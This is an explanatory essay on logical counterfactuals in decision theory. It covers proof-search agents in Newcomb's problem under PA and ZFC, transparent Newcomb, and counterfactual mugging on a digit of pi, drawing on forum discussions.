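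*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works out two versions of Newcomb's problem using proof searches in PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that PA is sound. In both versions, the predictor fills the big box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take that box alone. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

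In the first version, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some large length N. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. One direction holds because PA is sound, and the other because PA can verify the agent's finite search. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and receives the money.

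The second version swaps the searches, so the predictor searches ZFC up to length N and the agent searches all of PA. Because the predictor's search is finite, PA proves what the prediction is. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds nothing better and again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

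The second agent is arguably right, because PA doesn't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A commenter on the post grants this but worries that PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing" and doesn't prove that it gets $1,000,000. Under Garrabrant's conjecture, "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing" is a valid counterfactual. If PA refuted "the agent takes one box", then by explosion the agent would find a proof that one box yields $1,001,000, and would take one box. So PA can't refute that premise, and a provable conditional with an irrefutable premise easily meets the length condition.

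When a reader asked how the ratio would handle this problem, LaVictoire replied that existing versions of the problem fell outside the class of programs his conjecture covered. For an analogous extension, with ZFC and its soundness as axioms, he guessed that $1,000,000 and nothing would each have a ratio of about 1/2 if the agent took one box, but he wasn't sure. Taking one box doesn't guarantee the $1,000,000, because there must also be a proof within the predictor's limit that the agent will take one box, and supposing that it does so doesn't provide that proof.

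An agent that used these values to choose would value one box at about $500,000 and both boxes at $1,000, so it would take one. But it would no longer be the program for which LaVictoire made his guess. Since the new agent really does take one box, supposing that it does adds nothing false to the axioms. The ratio is then 1 for whatever the predictor actually put in the box, which depends on whether the new agent's choice has a short enough proof. LaVictoire made no claim about the eventual outcome.

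### When the box is transparent

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the big box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes after seeing the big box full will therefore never find it full.

Suppose an agent that takes one box sees the million and asks what it would get by taking both. If it adds "the big box is full" to its axioms, a short proof gives $1,001,000. But under the problem's code, the box is empty if the agent takes both on seeing it full. Supposing that the agent takes both therefore contradicts the observation within a few lines of proof, so the conjecture gives no answer, and the ratio doesn't clearly favour any payoff.

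The agent can get an answer by leaving the observation out of its axioms and supposing that its program returns "both" when its input is a full box. A short proof then shows that the predictor would have left the box empty. If the agent's deliberation is long, the supposition has no short refutation and so meets the length condition. Proof length can therefore give the desired result, but only if the agent first ignores what it sees, which requires some other principle. Updateless decision theory supplies such a principle by evaluating a whole policy before any observations. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* leaves the problem to a future theory of this kind.

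### A bet on a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying costs the agent $100 and brings nothing in return.

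In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. The digit is 8, and Omega asks for $100 because it is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the $10,000 to an agent that pays when the digit is even, so the agent now has to care about a case that was never possible.

If the digit is odd, Omega must also determine what the agent would do if it were even. Nesov's Omega finds where the agent's program calculates whether the digit is odd, reverses the result, and runs the rest of the program. A commenter asked how this would work if the bet were about whether 0 is even, and concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a mathematical fact were different. The answer depends on how Omega is written, so an agent that knew Omega's code could rewrite itself to get the reward. But there is an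 objective answer to what the agent would do if it were told that the digit was even, because one can run the program on that input. Nesov replied that facts such as the parity of 0 are only harder to isolate in a program, because so much else depends on them.

Proof length also offers a way to specify Omega. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, one participant suggested a rule for the case in which the millionth digit is actually odd. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent doesn't pay", Omega should conclude that the agent would have paid. The second conditional can always be proved by first proving that the digit is odd. So Omega concludes that the agent would have paid if the agent's willingness to pay is much easier to prove than the digit's being odd.

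An immediate objection was that if the digit has a very short proof, no agent could make its own behaviour easier to prove, so it seems unfair to penalise an agent for failing to do so. The objector suggested that a mathematical fact may count as a coin toss only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. This fits with *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which distinguishes a "stupid" agent that can't calculate the outcome, and should agree to pay, from a "smart" one that can. But the suggestion makes the right choice depend on a comparison with no natural cut-off.

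The rule also works only from Omega's position. Omega judges the agent from outside and can choose which axioms to use. Once the agent has calculated the digit and stored the result, it can refute "the digit is odd" in one line, so it can't use proof length to evaluate that case. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares the request, from the agent's point of view, to being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. The agent would have to choose its policy before doing the calculation and then stick to it. It would also have to decide how long to think first, because an agent that commits too early may rely on very poor beliefs. One participant in a later discussion preferred agents that always take their calculations into account. Such agents lose out only if logical muggings are common, and in that case they could commit in advance.

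### Judging by results

A commenter on Garrabrant's original conjecture suggested working on the agent-simulates-predictor problem directly instead of looking for a definition of logical counterfactuals. One can test a solution to that problem by checking whether the agent gets the million, but there is no such test for a proposed definition of "legitimate consequence".

In this approach, proof length still measures what a limited predictor can work out. For the agent to treat the prediction as a consequence of its choice, there should be a short proof of "if the agent does this, the predictor foresees it". The commenter noted that such a proof isn't guaranteed, because the agent has to reason in a way the predictor can follow. The task is then to design an agent that others can predict, which is more definite than working out what would be true if a false statement were true.

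However, payoffs don't settle every case. A troll can punish any method of choosing, so judging a method by its payoffs requires deciding which problems are fair. Demski holds that supporters of the decision theory should be able to accept the troll's definition of a dumb reason, and some supporters of proof-based agents say that the troll fails this test. With the logical coin, it isn't clear what success means. The digit is even, and an agent that pays loses $100 in the only possible world. Paying counts as a success only if one also gives weight to the world in which the digit is odd, and deciding how the agent does in that world requires a logical counterfactual.
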